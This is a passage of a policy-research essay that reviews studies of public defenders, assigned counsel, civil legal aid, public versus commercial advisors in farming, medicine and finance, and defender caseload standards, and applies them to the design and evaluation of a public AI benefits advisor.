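In the three districts where Iyengar had details about the lawyers, differences in experience, law school, wages and caseload accounted for more than half of the gap. The panel attorneys were less experienced and had attended lower-ranked schools. They also settled fewer cases by plea, as one would expect of lawyers paid by the hour. Their wages were lower than the defenders', but Iyengar estimates that using them added about $61 million a year in court costs, more than was saved on wages.

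Pay differs less in San Francisco, where state bar guidelines call for assigned counsel to earn about as much as comparable public defenders. The defender's office there will represent only one person in a case with several defendants. One of its lawyers gets the papers about an hour before the first hearing and picks a client, and the other defendants get assigned counsel from a rotating list. The lawyer doesn't pick at random. The head of the office told Shem-Tov that his lawyers tried to choose whoever was in the most trouble, while people at the bar association suspected them of choosing the cases that were easiest to win. Neither pattern appears in the records of 7,164 defendants, where the ones the office chose looked no different from their codefendants in charges, criminal record, age or race.

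The defenders' clients had a conviction rate 3.9 percentage points lower, a 6.4 percent reduction, and were 22 percent less likely to go to prison. There was no clear effect on shorter terms in the local jail. These gains are much smaller than Philadelphia's, perhaps because San Francisco pays its assigned counsel properly, and perhaps because murder cases give a lawyer more to do. The estimates may also be slightly too low, because a defender who gets illegally obtained evidence thrown out also helps the codefendant, which narrows the measured gap.

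San Francisco's public defenders typically had about 6 years of experience, compared with 22 for assigned counsel. They had attended more selective universities and handled far more of the city's cases. When Shem-Tov controlled for traits like these, they explained nearly all the difference in convictions and almost none of the difference in prison terms, though the remaining estimates were too imprecise to rule out chance. The defenders' advantage therefore probably comes partly from who applies for the job and partly from the office they join.

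Other evidence suggests that low fees drive good lawyers away. Roach's *Indigent Defense Counsel, Attorney Quality, and Defendant Outcomes* (2014) also found significantly worse results with assigned counsel in felony cases from large urban counties between 1990 and 2004, according to The Journalist's Resource, a guide to research for reporters. Not all of these counties assigned lawyers by lottery, so Roach looked for places and years in which the type of lawyer seemed unrelated to the type of case. Anderson and Heaton cite his finding that when good lawyers can get better-paid work, the quality of those still willing to take appointments declines.

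A good lawyer is hard to identify from a CV. Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh (2026), in *Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System*, studied 180 court-appointed lawyers in Travis County, Texas. The county assigns misdemeanour cases from a rotating list, so the researchers could score each lawyer by how often charges were dismissed. Moving from a lawyer at the 10th percentile to one at the 90th raised the chance of dismissal by 6 percentage points, or 11 percent. The better lawyers had less experience and were less likely to have attended a top law school. A smaller improvement, of one standard deviation in the lawyers' scores, raised dismissals by 7.1 percent for Black defendants and 3.9 percent for white ones.

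This is hard to reconcile with Abrams and Yoon (2007), who studied random assignment within the public defender's office in Clark County, Nevada. Anderson and Heaton calculate from that study's figures that each extra year of experience there cut sentences by 1.7 percent. Perhaps experience helps more in an office where colleagues train one another than it does among lawyers who work alone, but nobody has tested that.

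Anderson and Heaton list about half a dozen older studies that found little or no difference between types of lawyer. One from 1975 rated public defenders and private attorneys as comparable, and one from 2010 found no direct effect on imprisonment or sentence length. Most of these studies adjusted for recorded differences between cases, the method that gave wrong results in both Philadelphia and San Francisco, so they are weak evidence that the type of lawyer makes no difference. None of the studies with random or near-random assignment found that assigned counsel did better overall.

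### The same lawyers, assigned and hired

In all the comparisons so far, public money paid both lawyers. *Is Your Lawyer a Lemon?* (Agan, Freedman and Owens, 2017) comes closer to testing public against private payment. In Bexar County, Texas, which includes San Antonio, most felony lawyers take assigned cases from the county as well as clients who hire them. With records of 64,209 felony charges filed between 2005 and 2013, the study could compare the same lawyer's assigned and privately paid cases in the same year.

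Clients with assigned lawyers were 18.3 percentage points more likely to be convicted than clients who hired their own. They were also poorer, had longer criminal records, and were less likely to be free before trial. These and similar differences between clients accounted for 44 percent of the gap, and differences between lawyers explained very little. The remaining 46 percent, or more than 8 points, was a difference in conviction rates between similar assigned and hiring clients of the same lawyer.

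The county's fees may be one reason. A lawyer who settled an assigned case with a guilty plea could claim a flat fee, typically $500 for a small drug case. A private client in a similar first-offence marijuana case might pay between $1,000 and $4,000. At San Antonio's median rate of $200 an hour, that covers 5 to 20 hours of work, compared with two and a half hours for the county's $500. For most of the study's first half, a lawyer who refused to settle had to bill by the hour at well below the market rate, and a judge could cut the bill. The same lawyers finished their assigned cases 13 percent faster than their private ones, and in a 2010 survey they reported spending less time on assigned cases and filing fewer motions in them.

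In July 2009 the county also began to pay a flat fee for getting a case dismissed, and outcomes for clients with assigned lawyers improved slightly afterwards. Agan and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, but it fits the other findings, in which lawyers for the poor did more of what the fee schedule rewarded. They pleaded cases quickly in San Antonio, which paid a flat fee for a plea, and took more cases to trial in Philadelphia, which paid for trials by the day.

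Another possible explanation is that people who choose their own lawyer find a better match. Agan and colleagues checked whether clients with randomly assigned lawyers did better when they happened to get the sort of lawyer that similar people hire, judged by race, sex, experience and distance from home. They found little sign that these clients did better. This is weak evidence against the idea that choosing an advisor is what protects a client, though clients may well choose based on qualities that no database records.

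The main weakness of the Texas comparison is that defendants were not assigned at random to pay for a lawyer or not. Someone with a promising case has more reason to raise a lawyer's fee, and a family that can raise it may also help in other ways. Agan and colleagues ran several checks and concluded that unrecorded differences between cases probably play a small part. In the published version, Agan, Freedman and Owens (2021) conclude that reforms should focus on the incentives of assigned counsel, since the main problem is not that bad lawyers take the work. Evidence on hourly pay also suggests that incentives matter. Mikdash and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Landon in which a statewide cut in the hourly rate was associated with a 5.5 percent fall in the likelihood of dismissal and a 6.5 percent rise in the likelihood of imprisonment, though they doubt that the cases in Landon's setting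 were assigned at random.

### Civil legal aid and the offer of help

An American charged with a felony will get a lawyer of some kind, but someone appealing a benefit decision may get nobody. Trials of civil legal aid can therefore test whether free help is better than whatever people manage without it.

The trial closest to the case of the man with the bad back concerned unemployment benefits. D. James Greiner and Cassandra Wolos Pattanayak, in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (2012), worked with the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, a clinic run by law students. The bureau drew lots to decide which of 207 callers with upcoming hearings would be offered representation. Of those offered it, 76 percent won, compared with 72 percent of the rest. With so few people, that difference could easily be chance. The offer also delayed the decision by about two weeks, a real hardship for someone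 with no income.

Many of the callers who got no offer found a representative somewhere else, so the trial compared an offer from one clinic with everything else available in Massachusetts. Its result therefore doesn't show that the students were useless. Anderson and Heaton had to deal with the same problem of switching in Philadelphia. If the offer raised the share of people with a representative by 50 percentage points, a 4-point gain from the offer would imply an 8-point gain from having a representative, with twice the uncertainty. A funder deciding whether to pay for the clinic wants to know the effect of the offer, because it can only make offers, while a claimant who already has a representative on the phone cares about the effect of having one.

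Help might have added little for other reasons too. The officials who decide these appeals question the witnesses themselves, which does some of a lawyer's work for claimants who come alone. Nearly three-quarters of the comparison group won anyway. Everyone in the trial also had a hearing coming up and had contacted a law clinic about it. The trial did not measure how much good advice would help someone who is still deciding whether to appeal, like the man with the bad back.

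Greiner, Pattanayak and Jonathan Hennessy then ran two trials with Massachusetts tenants facing eviction. Every tenant got some help, and a lottery decided who was also offered a lawyer for the whole case. *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (2013) reports the trial in a district court, where the basic help was instruction and assistance with the court forms. About two-thirds of the tenants offered a lawyer kept their homes, compared with about one-third of the others. *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (2012) reports the trial in a specialist housing court, where tenants without the offer could use a lawyer who was there for the day. The offer of full representation made no clear difference in that trial.

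The two trials differed in too many ways to tell which difference mattered. The legal aid organisations chose their clients differently, and the lawyers in the district court fought harder, filing more motions and demanding more jury trials. A specialist judge may also do more for an unrepresented tenant. It is plausible that a few minutes with a lawyer in the courthouse provides much of the benefit in an ordinary case, and that forms and instructions don't provide it in a hard one.

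Earlier, Carroll Seron, Martin Frankel, Gregg Van Ryzin and Jean Kovath had run a trial with 268 tenants in New York City's housing court. As they report in *The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants in New York City's Housing Court* (2001), final judgments went against 22 percent of tenants with a lawyer and 51 percent of those without one. The difference may have been so large because tenants without a lawyer often had to face the landlord's lawyer alone.

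New York has since promised lawyers to low-income tenants facing eviction. It introduced the programme a few ZIP codes at a time, which allowed Michael Cassidy and Janet Currie to compare tenants in areas that had it with tenants in areas that did not yet have it. In *The Effects of Legal Representation on Tenant Outcomes in Housing Court* (2023), they found that tenants with lawyers were less likely to lose possession of their homes in court, owed less when they lost, and faced fewer eviction warrants. This is better evidence than a small trial of what a large public service can do, because a citywide programme has to hire hundreds of lawyers and cannot pick the most promising clients.

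### What the comparisons isolate

Most of the criminal studies hold the source of the money constant and vary the way it reaches the lawyer.

| Study | Lawyers compared | Source of money | Form of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and Heaton | Public defenders and assigned counsel | County for both | Salary; flat fee plus trial days |
| Iyengar | Public defenders and panel attorneys | Federal government for both | Salary; hourly rate |
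| Shem-Tov | Public defenders and assigned counsel | Public funds for both | Salary; court payments at a similar level |
| Agan and colleagues | The same lawyers, assigned and hired | County; client | Court fee schedule; market fees |

The Texas study is the only one that includes a paying client and the only one without random assignment. It found that the same lawyer did worse when the county paid. Taken alone, that looks bad for public provision, but the county paid a quarter of what the market might pay for the same case. In the other three studies, public money produced better results when it went to a salaried office.

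Nobody has randomly assigned defendants to either public defenders or lawyers they hire themselves, and it is hard to see how anyone could. The closest evidence is a descriptive comparison, *Who's Better at Defending Criminals?* (Cohen, 2014), which found that public defenders and private attorneys got similar results, and that assigned counsel did worse than public defenders. Because people who hire lawyers tend to have shorter criminal records, the similar results might even overstate how well private attorneys perform. That inference is risky to rely on, given how much adjustment changed the figures elsewhere.

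Still, wherever there is evidence, salaried defenders and hired lawyers both do better than assigned counsel, and nobody has shown a clear gap between the first two. That suggests the way an advisor is paid and supported matters more than whether the state or the client pays. Governments often choose assigned counsel, the worst of the three. *The Problematic Structure of Indigent Defense Delivery*, in the Michigan Law Review, notes that in most parts of the United States a poor defendant does not get a full-time salaried public defender.

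The results also show that public payment does not in itself make an advisor disloyal. The government pays public defenders to oppose it in court, and Philadelphia's defenders did this well enough to spare many of their clients life in prison. These studies can't show whether the defenders could have been more loyal, because a pressure that affected both kinds of lawyer equally would not appear in the difference between their results.

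### From lawyers to an AI advisor

The lesson about fees applies most directly to AI advisors. The quick pleas in San Antonio support the prediction that an AI company paid per conversation would hold more conversations and read fewer medical files.

Philadelphia's defenders also had a second lawyer on every case, investigators to find missing facts, and money they could spend without asking a judge. An AI advisor could have similar support, with a second model to check the first, access to the relevant records, and specialists to take over difficult cases. The budget for this support would have to be outside the control of the agency whose decisions users are appealing.

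Other parts of the comparison do not apply to AI advisors. Some of the defenders' advantage in San Francisco and in the federal courts came from who chose to become a defender, which has no equivalent for a model. Much of the defenders' work also went beyond giving advice. They bargained with prosecutors, and they visited a client until he trusted them enough to hear that he should plead guilty. A chatbot can give the same advice, but these studies did not test whether he would listen. An AI advisor is more like the lesser form of help in the Massachusetts eviction studies, where tenants got instructions and assistance with forms and then went to court alone. In one of the courts studied, tenants who got only this help lost their homes about twice as often as tenants who were offered a lawyer.

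Lawyers also vary, and they make different mistakes. In Travis County a defendant could be assigned a good lawyer or a poor one, but a poor one harmed only his own clients. Everyone who used a public AI advisor would get the same one. If it got the rule on back payments wrong, it would give bad advice to every claimant the rule applied to until somebody noticed. But a correction would reach all of them at once, and 180 lawyers can't be improved in a comparable way.

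The studies' method of random assignment applies to AI advisors better than any of their results do. A public body could randomly choose which refused claimants to invite to use its advisor, then check a year later who appealed, who won and how much they received. It should compare everyone it invited with everyone it did not, because people who accept an invitation will differ from those who ignore it. It would also need separate results for different groups of claimants, since lawyer quality in Travis County mattered nearly twice as much to Black defendants as to white ones.

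Such a trial would have the same complication as the one at the Harvard clinic, because claimants without an invitation could ask ChatGPT. That would make it a poor test of whether AI advice is better than none. But if most of those uninvited claimants asked a commercial chatbot, the trial would compare public with commercial advice, which the studies of lawyers have never done with a lottery.

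## Comparisons of public and commercial advice in farming, medicine and finance

In farming, medicine and finance, many advisors also sell something, and researchers have compared some of them with advisors who don't. A Swiss cherry grower with flies in the orchard can ask a government advisor or the company that sells the insecticide. An American veteran over 65 can use a government hospital or a private one. Studies of lawyers rarely include this kind of choice, because most compare one publicly paid lawyer with another.

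### Fruit growers and pesticide sellers

The spotted-wing drosophila is a fruit fly that reached Switzerland fairly recently. Growers can put up nets and keep the orchard clean, or they can spray pesticides. No method works completely and some cost more than they save, so growers look for advice, either from public extension (government-funded advice to farmers) or from firms that make and sell pesticides.

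Wuepper, Roleff and Finger compared public and commercial advice in *Does It Matter Who Advises Farmers?* (2021), using surveys of 733 non-organic fruit and wine farms from 2016 to 2018. Growers who got information from public services were 9 to 10 percent more likely to use preventive measures such as nets. Those who got it from pesticide firms were 8 to 9 percent more likely to use synthetic insecticides. In their summary for Agrarforschung Schweiz, *Public and Private Extension Influence Pest-Control Strategies*, the researchers write that the farms using private advice differed in size and specialisation, which the analysis took into account. They add in the paper's abstract, reprinted by the food-research website TABLE, that unrecorded differences are unlikely to explain the results.

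One such difference remains a concern, because the survey counted public advice only when the grower had made some effort to get it, such as attending an event or subscribing to a newsletter. Growers who make that effort might have put up nets anyway.

It is also unclear whose advice was better for growers. The study recorded what they did about the flies, but its results do not show who lost less fruit or made more money. Governments have their own reasons to want less pesticide used, and a public advisor might recommend nets to protect rivers. The study is good evidence that advice leans towards what its funder wants, which is a warning about public advisors as well as commercial ones. However, growers used kaolin, a mineral powder that deters the fly harmlessly, about equally whoever advised them, so the pesticide firms did not steer them away from every alternative.

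*Does It Matter Who Scouts?* (Lichtenberg and Berlind, 2005) suggests that training matters as well as motive. Lichtenberg and Berlind surveyed Maryland growers about scouting, which means inspecting a field for pests before deciding whether to spray. Some growers used scouts trained and supervised by the public extension service, some used employees of chemical dealers, and some did it themselves. Soybean growers with extension-trained scouts had significantly lower demand for pesticides. The results partly supported doubts about scouting by dealers' employees, but also about scouting by growers, who earn no commission on the pesticides they use.

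### France separates advice from sales

France tried to remove the sales motive from pesticide advice by law. Pesticide dealers there had long advised the farmers they sold to, although they could not tie an advisor's pay to sales. From January 2021, a business could sell pesticides or advise on their use, but not both. Most farmers also had to get independent "strategic" advice, normally twice in five years, to renew their permits to use pesticides.

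Two members of the National Assembly, Potier and Travert (2023), reviewed the results after two and a half years in *Bilan de la séparation des activités de vente et de conseil*. Officials had expected the big farm co-operatives, which sell 60 percent of the country's pesticides, to keep advising and stop selling, but only two did. Independent advisors could not meet the demand. Many dealers that had chosen to sell kept giving advice orally, which officials knew about but found hard to police. Potier and Travert could not measure the effect on pesticide use precisely, but their interviews led them to think it was small.

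Farmers didn't much want the new advice either. Lobjoit and Zunino (2024), two inspectors for the agriculture ministry, report in *Mission d'appui sur la réforme du conseil stratégique* that farmers saw an outside advisor who would visit for one day every two or three years as out of touch. Most wanted only the certificate. They trusted the technicians who already knew the farm and visited during the season, many of whom worked for dealers.

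The government first postponed the deadlines. A law of August 2025 then let businesses combine sales and advice again, as the Ministère de l'Agriculture confirms. *Comprendre la loi Duplomb et ses conséquences sur le Certiphyto*, from the ministry's regional office DRAAF Bretagne, explains that the law also ended the compulsory strategic advice.

This is weak evidence against independent advice, because France banned the advisors farmers knew without first having enough others to replace them. It is better evidence about the effects of bans. If a government banned commercial chatbots from advising on benefits and offered something slow or unfamiliar instead, people would probably keep asking the chatbots, and the companies would have less reason to keep records of the answers.

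### Veterans in ambulances

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs 170 medical centres and employs its own doctors. Its funding depends mainly on the needs of its enrolled veterans, while private hospitals earn most of their income from fees for each service. Veterans aged 65 and over can use either, because Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people, covers them at private hospitals.

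Sicker veterans tend to choose the VA, so a simple comparison of death rates would make its care look worse than it is. *Is There a VA Advantage?* (Chan, Card and Taylor, 2022) avoids this problem by using differences between ambulance companies. In many places several companies answer emergency calls, and which one comes is more or less a matter of chance. Some companies take veterans to the VA more often than others do. The study compared veterans who got different companies but came from the same zip code and had similar past use of hospitals and the same type of pick-up location and ambulance service. The method is the same as in the Philadelphia murder study, with the ambulance company in place of the clerk's log.

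The data covered 401,319 rides between 2001 and 2014. Going to the VA cut the chance of dying within 28 days by 4.5 percentage points, or 46 percent, which implies a fall from about 10 percent to a little over 5. The plausible range for the reduction is 1.1 to 8.0 points. Most of the difference arose in the first week, and it lasted. Ordinary statistical adjustment gave a benefit of only about 2.4 points, which made the public service look worse than it was, the opposite of what happened in San Francisco.

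VA care also cost $2,598 less over the 28 days, or 21 percent. Private hospitals reported far more intensive procedures, while the VA reported more cheap services such as telephone calls, for which Medicare pays little. Chan and colleagues think some of this gap reflects billing, since a private hospital earns more by recording a case as complicated. In a related BMJ paper, quoted in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Study suggests veterans are more likely to survive after receiving emergency care* (2022), they mention salaries as a VA feature that avoids incentives to overtreat or undertreat.

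Salaries are probably only part of the explanation. The VA has had shared electronic records since the 1990s, so an emergency doctor can look up what the patient's other doctors have done. Chan and colleagues also looked at veterans who used only private hospitals. Before about 2010, these veterans gained almost nothing from being taken to their usual hospital. After new laws pushed private hospitals to adopt electronic records and co-ordinate care, going to the usual hospital raised survival by about 1.9 percentage points. This is only suggestive evidence that access to a patient's history helps doctors save lives.

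Not all the evidence favours public hospitals. Frakes, Gruber and Justicz (2020), cited by Chan and colleagues, followed military mothers who moved between births and so delivered in two different hospitals. Private hospitals spent more on the mothers but had fewer complications.

### Indian doctors with two clinics

Das, Holla and colleagues (2016) studied health care in rural India in *Quality and Accountability in Health Care Delivery* and found almost the reverse of the VA result. They trained local people to play patients with symptoms of angina or asthma, or parents of a child with dysentery, and sent them to public and private clinics. Because the researchers had scripted the symptoms, they knew which questions a doctor should ask and which treatment was correct.

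Most of the private providers had no medical qualification, but they completed more of the checklist of questions and examinations than the public providers did and recommended the correct treatment equally often. Some doctors worked in both a public clinic and their own private practice, and the actors visited them in both places with the same complaints. The same doctors did better on every measure of quality in their private practices.

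The San Antonio lawyers also served clients worse when public money paid for the work, but they earned a small fee per case. Public doctors in India receive a salary, and those who were paid more did no better work. Their situation is very close to that of the salaried advisor who skips the medical file.

The studies found public hospitals better in America and public clinics worse in India partly because they compared different things. Das and colleagues compared the same doctors in public and private workplaces, which shows what can happen to doctors' effort when their salary doesn't depend on it. Chan and colleagues compared a whole organisation, the VA, with its competitors. VA doctors are also salaried, but they have the patient's records and colleagues to consult, and their employer will have to treat the same patient again if the first treatment fails.

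The private alternatives also differ in how well patients can judge them and switch between them. A villager who pays for a visit can notice whether the doctor asks questions and can try another clinic next time, while a veteran in an ambulance has little chance to do either. Even the villager's choice has limits, because patients can see a doctor's effort more easily than the doctor's accuracy. Das and colleagues found that higher prices were associated with more correct treatment but also more unnecessary treatment.

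Doctors who work in both a public and a private clinic may have another reason to put in less effort at the public one, since poor free care sends patients to the paid clinic. A difference in quality alone can't show whether this happened. But the possibility is a reason for caution about contractors, because a company that ran a public AI advisor while selling its own chatbot would lose customers if the free service became too good.

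### Undercover savers

The cleanest evidence on steering comes from finance. For *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) had trained auditors visit financial advisors in the Boston area and pose as people who wanted help with their savings. Each auditor brought one of several portfolios. One was built by buying whatever had recently gone up, a mistake that benefits advisors because it leads to more trading. Another was already diversified across index funds with very low fees, which left an advisor little to earn.

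A loyal advisor would have told the second client to leave the money alone. The advisors instead pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even to clients whose portfolios needed no changes. They also encouraged clients who were chasing returns. A third portfolio held a lot of the client's employer's stock. Sound advice to that client is weak evidence of loyalty, because moving the money into funds would have both helped the client and earned the advisor fees.

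Schoar later told Congress that uninformed customers make the problem worse, since advisors who exaggerate can lure them away from honest ones. The audit can't show how many advisors are inclined to be honest but can't make a living that way. It also included no public advisors, so it measured the conflict of interest but didn't test public advice as a remedy.

### Banning commissions, or disclosing them

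Britain banned commissions on retail investment advice at the end of 2012, and clients have since paid their advisors directly. A review for the regulator by the consultancy Europe Economics, *Retail Distribution Review Post Implementation Review* (2014), found that sales of products that had paid high commissions fell, while sales of those that had paid little or nothing, such as index trackers, rose. Some of this shift might have happened without the ban, because low-cost funds were already becoming more popular and the same reform required advisors to be better qualified. But the shift was in the direction one would expect if commissions had been influencing the advice.

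*Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (Egan, Ge and Tang, 2022) provides similar evidence from the United States. It studied variable annuities, a retirement product on which brokers earned more for selling worse versions. After the Labor Department proposed in 2016 to make brokers put retirement savers' interests first, sales of high-expense annuities fell by 52 percent. A court later struck the rule down.

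The British ban on commissions left some savers with no advice instead of biased advice. Commissions had let people get advice without paying up front, and many did not want to pay once they could see the fee. Advisors also lost interest in small accounts. The *Financial Advice Market Review* (2016), by the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority, reports that the share of firms that wanted clients to have more than £100,000 rose from about 13 percent in 2013 to 32 percent in 2015. Whether savers were better off without advice depends on how bad the old advice was. For someone who would otherwise leave everything in a current account, even a mediocre fund with high fees could be an improvement.

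Disclosure rules have a worse record than bans, though they seem gentler. Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017) sent auditors to life insurance agents in India, who routinely recommended unsuitable policies that paid high commissions. When the regulator made agents disclose their commission on one type of policy, they switched to recommending other high-commission policies that the rule didn't cover. In a laboratory experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (*The Dirt on Coming Clean*, 2005), people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from an advisor who had seen it more closely. Some advisors earned more when the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The guessers allowed for some of the exaggeration, but not enough.

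A label saying that a company paid for a chatbot's answer could fail in two ways. The commercial influence might move to a part of the service that needs no label, and a user with no idea of the right answer would not know how much to discount the advice.

### Free guidance that few people use

If a ban on commissions leaves small savers without advice, a government can provide it. Britain has done this through Pension Wise since April 2015, when it began letting people over 55 withdraw their pension savings more or less as they liked. Anyone over 50 with that kind of pension can get a free appointment. A levy on financial firms pays for the service, and those firms have no say in what the guides tell people. The guides explain the options, the tax and the common scams, but may not recommend an option.

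More than nine in ten Pension Wise users say they are satisfied. That is mildly encouraging, but people can be satisfied with advice whose quality they can't judge. The larger problem is that most of the people the service was meant for didn't use it, even though it was free and impartial. In 2022 the House of Commons Work and Pensions Committee complained that people had used Pension Wise first for only about 14 percent of the pension pots they drew on.

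The Behavioural Insights Team, a company that began as a unit of the British government, tested a way to raise attendance. When people rang their pension provider about taking money out, some were randomly chosen and were offered help booking the appointment during the call. About 11 percent of them attended one, compared with about 3 percent of the others. The effect was large for such a small change, though most people still didn't go. Since June 2022, providers have had to make a similar offer.

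Every US state has a State Health Insurance Assistance Program, which uses federal money and many volunteers to help people choose Medicare coverage. Its counsellors don't sell insurance or anything else. Insurance brokers also help for free, but in 2024 an insurer could pay a broker up to $611 in most states for enrolling a new member in a private Medicare Advantage plan, and only $100 for a separate drug plan. Public counselling is meant to avoid this kind of conflict of interest, but many people don't ask anyone for help. KFF, a health policy research group, has found that around seven in ten people on Medicare don't compare plans in a typical enrolment season.

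In *Comparison Friction* (2012), Kling, Mullainathan and colleagues tried sending people information instead of waiting for them to ask. They randomly chose half of a group of older people in Wisconsin with Medicare drug plans to get a letter showing what their own drugs would cost under different plans. The other half got a letter pointing to the official website, where the same information was free. Of those who got the personal letter, 28 percent changed plans, compared with 17 percent of the others. The personal letter lowered its recipients' predicted costs by an average of about $100 a year.

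*Is Unbiased Financial Advice to Retail Investors Sufficient?* (Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues, 2012) describes a German trial with more discouraging results. A large brokerage offered free, unbiased advice to about 8,000 randomly chosen customers, and about 5 percent accepted. Those who most needed help were the least likely to accept, and those who did accept hardly followed the advice. Some customers may have doubted that the advice was unbiased because the brokerage was a private company. A government would face similar doubts if it advised people on claims against itself.

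### Steering, effort and reach

The studies answer different questions, and the table lists what each design can and can't show.

| Design | Example | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey with statistical controls | Wuepper and colleagues | Whether people with different advisors act differently | For certain, that the advice caused it |
| Near-random assignment to an institution | Chan and colleagues | What a whole public system achieves | Which part of the system achieved it |
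| Actors visiting the same doctor in two jobs | Das and colleagues | How the workplace changes effort | How a better-run public clinic would do |
| Undercover audit of sellers | Mullainathan and colleagues | Whether advisors steer when the right answer is clear | What real clients do, or what a public advisor would say |
| Before and after a ban | Europe Economics | Whether sales move away from high commissions | How much would have changed anyway |
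| Random offer of free advice | Bhattacharya and colleagues | Who accepts, and whether they follow it | How those who declined would have fared |

Removing the sales motive seems to reduce steering. The evidence is strongest in finance, where the British ban and the American proposal both moved sales away from the products that paid sellers best. But removing the motive does not by itself make advisers work harder, as the Indian clinics show, or lead more people to seek advice.

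An AI advisor could reach more people, since it needs no appointment and is available at any hour. But easy access was not enough for the German brokerage's customers, who were offered free advice, or for Medicare enrollees, who could use the website all night. The letter that worked in Wisconsin gave each reader a finished comparison. For the man with the bad back, the equivalent would be a refusal letter that explained his 60 days and his back payments and linked to an advisor that had already read his file.

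But the agency that refused him writes that letter, and it might prefer that he not find the advisor, just as a British pension provider might prefer that its customers not hear about alternatives. Britain dealt with this by requiring providers to offer the appointment. A benefits agency would need a similar duty, and someone outside the agency would need to check that it complied.

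## Workload studies and the effect of too many cases

If every refusal letter referred its recipient to an advisor, many more people would ask for advice, and the advisor's budget might not grow with demand. Public defender offices have had this problem for decades. They can seldom turn clients away, so they have mostly responded by giving each lawyer more cases.

### How experts decide what a lawyer can carry

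In 1973 a US federal commission, the National Advisory Commission on Criminal Justice Standards and Goals, recommended that a public defender take no more than 150 felonies (serious crimes) or 400 misdemeanours (lesser ones) a year. All felonies count equally towards the limit, whether murder or car theft. The commission relied on lawyers' opinions and did not time any cases. In a working year of 2,080 hours (40 hours a week with no holidays), the limits allow about 14 hours for a felony and 5 for a misdemeanour.

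Nicholas Pace, Malia Brink, Cynthia Lee and Stephen Hanlon proposed replacements in the *National Public Defense Workload Study* (2023), which the research organisation RAND published. They reviewed 17 earlier state studies and recruited 33 experienced defence lawyers to estimate the average number of hours a lawyer needs to represent a client properly in each type of case. They used the Delphi method, in which panel members give their own estimates, see and discuss the group's answers, and estimate again until they roughly agree.

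| Type of case | Hours per case | Cases a lawyer could finish in 2,080 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Felony that could bring life without parole | 286 | 7 |
| Murder | 248 | 8 |
| Serious sexual offence | 167 | 12 |
| Other serious felony | 99 | 21 |
| Mid-level felony | 57 | 36 |
| Low-level felony | 35 | 59 |
| Serious drink- or drug-driving | 33 | 63 |
| Lesser drink- or drug-driving | 19 | 109 |
| Serious misdemeanour | 22.3 | 93 |
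| Minor misdemeanour | 13.8 | 150 |
| Breach of probation or parole | 13.5 | 154 |

By these figures, a lawyer with 150 low-level felonies, the old maximum, has 5,250 hours of work a year. Even the new figures overstate the time a lawyer has, because they assume 2,080 hours a year on cases, and nobody spends that many. Washington State's bar association assumes 1,650, according to Robert Boruchowitz's *Public Defense Crisis is an Opportunity for Change* (Washington State Bar News, 2026). That is enough for 47 low-level felonies or about 120 minor misdemeanours, the limits the state's Supreme Court has adopted.

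### The trouble with asking lawyers

The panel consisted of defence lawyers, who have an interest in smaller caseloads. They estimated how much time good work takes, but nobody checked whether clients do better with 35 hours than with 25. The panel also did not have to weigh ten extra hours for one client against leaving another without a lawyer.

A different panel can also produce very different numbers. Labriola, Farley and colleagues (2015), in *Indigent Defense Reforms in Brooklyn, New York*, asked two groups of ten defenders for similar estimates. The groups estimated 5 hours for an ordinary misdemeanour, against the national panel's 14 or 22, but 38 hours for a drink-driving case, more than either national figure. Local conditions explain part of this. More than half of New York City's misdemeanours end at the first hearing, and the Brooklyn lawyers said they spent about half their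 time on a drink-driving case waiting in court. Starting from another study's figures may also have pulled the groups' answers towards them. Labriola and colleagues call the method "highly imprecise" and recommend using the hours mainly to compare one type of case with another.

They also surveyed 246 Brooklyn defenders, whose offices then averaged 358 misdemeanours per lawyer each year, or the equivalent in felonies. That is more than double the national study's limit for the simplest misdemeanours. Yet for 43 of 53 tasks, over 80 percent of the lawyers said they had enough time at least frequently. Around a third seldom or never had time to meet clients in custody, examine the physical evidence or visit the scene. Brooklyn's cases may be quicker, or lawyers may get used to having too little time. Clinton, a supervising lawyer at New York's Legal Aid Society, argues that defenders have done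 so much with so little for so long that it has become the norm.

Clinton was defending the national study against the law professor John Gross, a fellow supporter of public defence who doubts that it is sound. Timing what lawyers do now would avoid relying on their opinions, but it would build the present shortage into the standard. Some state studies record lawyers' hours first and then ask a panel what to add. The national figures seem good enough to show that 150 felonies is far too many, but not that 59 is the right number.

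### What lawyers leave out

Overloaded lawyers still turn up in court, so the work they leave undone tends to be work that the judge and the client don't see. For *California Public Defense Workloads and Staffing* (2025), Brink, Charles and colleagues visited nine counties, held focus groups and surveyed chief defenders. Lawyers said they often could not meet clients, investigate the facts, research the law, file motions or prepare for trial. Public defender offices typically had 20 to 45 percent fewer lawyers than the prosecutors' offices they faced. None of the 33 offices with verified staffing figures had the recommended number of investigators, social workers and other support staff, so lawyers spent time filing papers and requesting records. When a lawyer left, the others took on that lawyer's cases, and some of them then left too.

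Brink also co-wrote the national study, and most of this evidence is testimony from people who want more money for their offices. But chief defenders also had reasons to keep quiet. Some had not tried to slow new appointments because they feared county officials would retaliate by cutting their budgets.

A guilty plea is usually the quickest way to close a case, so an overloaded defender on a salary has the same reason to encourage one as the flat-fee lawyers in San Antonio. The ACLU of Southern California, a civil liberties group that campaigns on the issue, claims that people in Kern County have pleaded guilty without speaking to a lawyer. It also calculates that public defenders in Los Angeles would each need at least 4,160 hours a year to handle their workloads properly, a figure based on the national panel's estimates.

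Gross (2026), in *Caseload Transparency*, describes overload as a conflict of interest among a lawyer's clients, because time spent on one is unavailable to the others. Ethics rules require overloaded lawyers to refuse new cases, but they rarely do. Gross proposes that defenders instead disclose their caseloads to clients and judges. He expects many defendants to refuse an overloaded lawyer and represent themselves, and hopes that the resulting crisis in the courts would force governments to act. This plan puts the defendants' cases at risk, but the disclosure itself seems hard to object to.

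### Does a lighter load change the result?

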